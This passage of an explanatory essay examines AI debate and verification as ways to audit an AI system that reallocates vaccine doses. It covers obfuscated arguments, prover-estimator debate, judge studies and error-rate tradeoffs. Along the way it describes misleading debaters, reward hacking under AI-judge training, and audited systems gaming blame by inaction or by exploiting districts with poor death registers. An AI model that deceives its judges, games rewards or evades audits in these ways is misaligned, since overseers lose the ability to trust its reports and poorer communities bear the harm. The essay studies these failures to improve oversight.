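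The judge can check one disputed fact instead of following the whole argument. Suppose the vaccine system claims that the campaign reached enough people to stop an outbreak, and its opponent disputes the coverage figure for the largest town. The system points to the clinic's total, and the opponent replies that the clinic counted second visits as new patients. The judge can then check this by counting the patients in one register.

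Debaters can also mislead with true claims. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Some dishonest debaters made claims that were each correct but misleading together, so the researchers added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported. In the vaccine case, this would let the opponent accept the shipping log and argue that it's irrelevant.

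They had no fix for another problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. For example, a debater might claim that a huge number is prime because it has no prime factor below some point and none above it. The opponent can prove quickly that the number isn't prime, so at least one half of the claim must be false. But to show which half, the opponent would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for a large enough number.

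An honest argument can look the same as a dishonest one to a judge who has time to check only a few steps. Every step of the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step the judge checks in the dishonest one.

### Making the other side estimate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reduced this problem by no longer requiring the opponent to locate the error. Their protocol has a prover and an estimator:

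1. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to them.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover gets a larger reward for exposing a bigger mistake, but only if it correctly says whether the estimate was too high or too low. Suppose one of five subclaims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator can give each an 80% chance of being true. The one the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by 20 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way again, the next estimate is off by about 4 points and the one after that by less than 1, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

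Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can beat any estimator in this game if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. They also prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low without vastly more computing power, even if the argument is unstable. The bound on that computing power includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims per round. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so the prover has to split its argument into only a few parts at a time. The second result holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct ruling in any particular audit.

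An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest doubt anyone has about a single subclaim, and ρ, which should be small, measures how much such doubts can grow in the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A chain of five steps that must all hold has ρ = 5, so a 1% doubt about each step can produce a 5% doubt about the conclusion. With 100 steps, the same 1% doubt about each could make the conclusion completely unreliable.

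The protocol rejects some true arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones with the same structure. An honest system that relied on a long chain of delicate reasoning would lose.

The theory is still being worked out. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the stability condition further. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran what they describe as the first end-to-end test of this kind of debate with language models. They report misaligned incentives even though they designed the rewards to fit the theory.

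### How well judges do

The experiment most relevant to an auditor is probably in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether specific claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, while in others a single AI adviser argued for a side chosen at random.

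Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the adviser argued against a judge who had started out right, the judge ended up wrong about half the time. An auditor who reads only the system's own justification is in the position of those judges, so even an imperfect opponent seems worth having. (Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.)

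For debate to help, the judge has to be reasonably capable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but didn't help weaker AI judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested AI judges on code, logic and maths in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). Debate beat a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. An agency that uses a small model as the judge to save money could lose the whole benefit.

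Debate may also limit adaptation during training. A Google DeepMind team trained models on maths problems with an AI judge's approval as the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when the models had no opponent, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Debate reduced this problem. The team also instructed the judge to reject any answer that relied on an advanced result without proving it. An auditor could adopt a similar rule and give no credit for a study that the system cites but can't produce.

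The debaters' confidence doesn't indicate who is right. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports on 60 policy debates between models that are now old. In 61.7% of them, each side put its own chance of winning at 75% or more, and average confidence rose as the debates went on.

Stronger systems are also harder to supervise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research on four oversight games, in which every method's success rate fell as the supervised system became stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so an agency would be among the first to rely on them.

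### What a debate can't supply

Researchers can score these judges because the questions have known answers, but there is no known answer to whether B had a 10% chance of an outbreak. Two systems could still narrow the dispute considerably, which is the aim of the cooperative method in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). They might agree that the answer depends on whether the risk was above 5%, and then on whether a workers' hostel made B unlike the 100 untreated districts. The judge can check that the hostel exists, but there is no record of what would have happened in B for even a clever opponent to find.

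A debate can't settle a welfare weight either. If one judge favours 1.5 and another favours 1, the same debate will produce two verdicts, and neither judge has made an error that the debaters could expose.

Barnes and Christiano also point out that debate checks step-by-step reasoning, not what a model has learned from patterns in data. The vaccine system may have seen thousands of districts and have a good sense of which ones are in danger. If it couldn't break that sense down into steps, it would lose the debate even when it was right.

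### The year-2000 computer repairs

The same thing can happen to people who prevent disasters. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing them. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

The Y2K fault was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer with an uncorrected date error gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The dispute is about how much of the repair spending was necessary. Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin point out that some countries did far less and also had few serious problems. They think repairing many systems after they failed would have been cheaper. Defenders reply that those countries depended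 less on old custom-built software and benefited from corrected products that suppliers had made for everyone.

If the defenders are right, comparing countries understates the value of the repairs, because the repairs also protected the countries that spent little. Vaccines can also protect places that did not receive them. If campaigns elsewhere stopped a virus from reaching the 100 untreated districts, their 3% outbreak rate is lower than the risk B would have faced in a region without campaigns, and the auditor would underestimate the programme's benefit. Using untreated districts far from any campaign, or records from before the campaigns began, would reduce this error.

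The programmers had a big advantage over the vaccine system because they could copy the old software, set the clock forward to 2000 and watch it fail. An auditor in 1999 could have checked a sample of repairs this way, but nobody can rerun events in district B.

### What the rules would favour

A rule that credits only checkable benefits will favour whatever people already measure. It counts registered deaths but leaves out fear, or the distress of parents who can't get a vaccine. If an accuser has to prove the harm, a system could also avoid blame by taking doses from districts with bad death registers, which will often be the poorest districts. The agency shouldn't treat a missing register as evidence that nobody died. It could estimate the deaths using data from similar districts with good records, or forbid transfers out of places where it can't measure the result.

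The rule also favours programmes with quick results. If one programme saves 3 lives this year and another saves 30 over two decades, an auditor can check the 3 now but must wait years to check most of the 30. Early signs of success help, but some good programmes don't produce any.

Auditing also favours doing nothing. If the system moves the doses, investigators find 12 deaths and demand a justification. If it leaves them in A and an outbreak kills 200 people in B, there may be no audit, because the system didn't do anything. A cautious system would learn to leave the doses where they are. Auditing a sample of the transfers that the system rejected would correct some of this, and would also help to detect one-sided forecasts.

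### Can verification make accountability worse?

*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) makes a more general argument against relying on verification. It examines cryptographic and statistical methods that let outsiders verify specific claims about an AI system without full access to it. These methods require someone to translate a messy governance question into a computation. Paris and colleagues argue that the translations rest on unexamined assumptions and contain systematic fallacies. A dishonest developer can exploit the resulting loopholes to gain more public trust than it deserves.

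Suppose a proof shows that a model scored 99% on a particular test set. The developer might have tuned the model to that set, so that it does badly on new cases. The proof would still be valid, but the public wanted to know how the model does on new cases. Similarly, an agency that replaces "did the campaign prevent an outbreak?" with "did the doses reach 70% of people?" can fully verify the answer to the second question but learn little about the first.

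The best reply is that without verification, people have to rely on the developer's word. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 public claims by 12 AI developers and could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them. Too little verification looks like the bigger problem today. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes systems that produce a checkable certificate with each result, so users don't have to trust the system itself.

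But the certificate is only as reliable as the specification, which states what it's supposed to prove. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), about AI agents that build verified software, acknowledges that this approach "moves trust; it does not remove it". Its partial solution is to test the specifications in other ways and list the ones that people still have to trust. This answers Paris and colleagues fairly well as long as somebody reads the list. Their criticism still applies to an auditor who reports that 90% of the premises passed without mentioning that the verdict depended on the other 10%.

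### Choosing which errors to make

No rule will approve every good transfer and refuse every bad one, so the agency has to choose between wrongly approving and wrongly refusing. Suppose, to keep it simple, that every honest case is a transfer that really does more good than harm, and every other case is one that doesn't. The agency is considering three rules, with invented error rates:

| Rule | Honest cases wrongly refused | Other cases wrongly approved |
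|---|---|---|
| Strict: credit only checkable benefits | 80% | 2% |
| Moderate: use base rates and early signs | 30% | 15% |
| Lenient: accept the system's figures unless something contradicts them | 5% | 60% |

If h is the share of honest cases, the expected loss per case is:

loss = h × (share wrongly refused) × (cost of a wrong refusal) + (1 − h) × (share wrongly approved) × (cost of a wrong approval)

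With equal weights and no future trust, refusing the vaccine transfer loses 10 lives if B's risk was 10%, and approving it loses 10 lives if there was no risk. Using 10 lives for both errors, the losses per 100 cases are:

| Share of honest cases | Strict | Moderate | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 165 | 545 |
| 50% | 410 | 225 | 325 |
| 90% | 722 | 285 | 105 |

The strict rule is best if fewer than about 21% of cases are honest, and the lenient rule is best above about 64%. In between, the agency should use the moderate one.

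The number of lives lost to each kind of error matters just as much. If a wrong approval loses 60 lives instead of 10, because it encourages the system to repeat the mistake, the strict rule becomes the best choice even when half the cases are honest. It loses 460 lives, compared with 600 under the moderate rule. If instead a wrong refusal loses 60 lives and a wrong approval loses 10, as might happen early in an epidemic, the lenient rule is best when half the cases are honest. It loses 450 lives, compared with 975 under the moderate rule.

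The agency can't treat the share of honest cases as fixed, though. If it adopts the lenient rule because 90% of cases are honest, systems that learn to exploit the rule will bring more bad cases. Once the honest share falls to 50%, the lenient rule loses 100 more lives per 100 cases than the moderate rule, under the original assumptions about lives lost.

Each refusal under a stricter starting rule adds an untreated district to the evidence, an advantage that the table leaves out. If the agency refuses 100 transfers to districts that the system rated at 10%, and about 10 of those districts have outbreaks, it has good evidence that the ratings were right and that it should relax the rule. But the people in those 10 districts will have gone through outbreaks without the transfers.
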